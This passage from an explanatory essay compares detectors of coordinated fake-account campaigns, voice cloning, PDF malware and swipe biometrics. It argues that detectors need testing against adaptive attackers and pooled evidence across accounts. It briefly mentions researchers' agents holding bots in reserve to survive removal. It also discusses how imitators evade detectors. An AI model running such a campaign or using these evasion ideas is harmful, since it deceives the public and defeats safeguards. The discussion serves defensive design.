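Using many accounts makes a campaign easier to detect, but it also helps the campaign survive. If a detector removes 90% of a 50-account campaign, five accounts remain, and the operator can replace the others. Kumar and colleagues' agents kept bots in reserve for this reason. Removing an account also comes too late for people who have already read its posts. A thief who makes one login attempt against a detector with the same 90% detection rate has no backup if it fails, and gains nothing from nearly passing.

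Some accounts, however, are not replaceable. Removing the few popular pro-Russia accounts that Two Six Technologies found would probably damage the campaign more than removing several hundred of the accounts that copied them.

### Is the likeness too loose to guide design?

The list arguably describes almost any detector. A smoke alarm also measures a proxy, and burnt toast can set it off. Features that fit fake accounts, cloned voices and PDF files may be too general to help anyone build a better check for any of them. Most practical defences are specific to one field. For example, a liveness check cannot detect whether fifty real people are posting on someone's orders, and a graph of followers cannot detect a mask.

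The objection is right about the first two features on the list, which follow almost directly from using a learned detector. But the comparison supports one practical lesson, which is to test a detector with people who are trying to beat it. Such a test can change which product a designer chooses. Of the three swipe-recognition systems that Khan and colleagues tested, SilentSense did best against ordinary impostors and worst against imitators, so a designer who relied on the standard test would have picked the system that was easiest to imitate.

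Wagner and Soto recommended in 2002 that every proposal for a new intrusion detector include a detailed analysis of evasion. According to the PDF studies, preparing for one known attack is not enough. Testers also need to attack the finished detector and have time to learn how it responds.

Pooling evidence across accounts exposed the Rome bots that Cresci and colleagues studied, but a phone that checks its owner's swipe has no group of accounts to search. A bank could compare attempts on different accounts to find a device or mask that keeps reappearing. That would help against a thief who attacks many customers, but not against a coworker who wants to unlock one phone.
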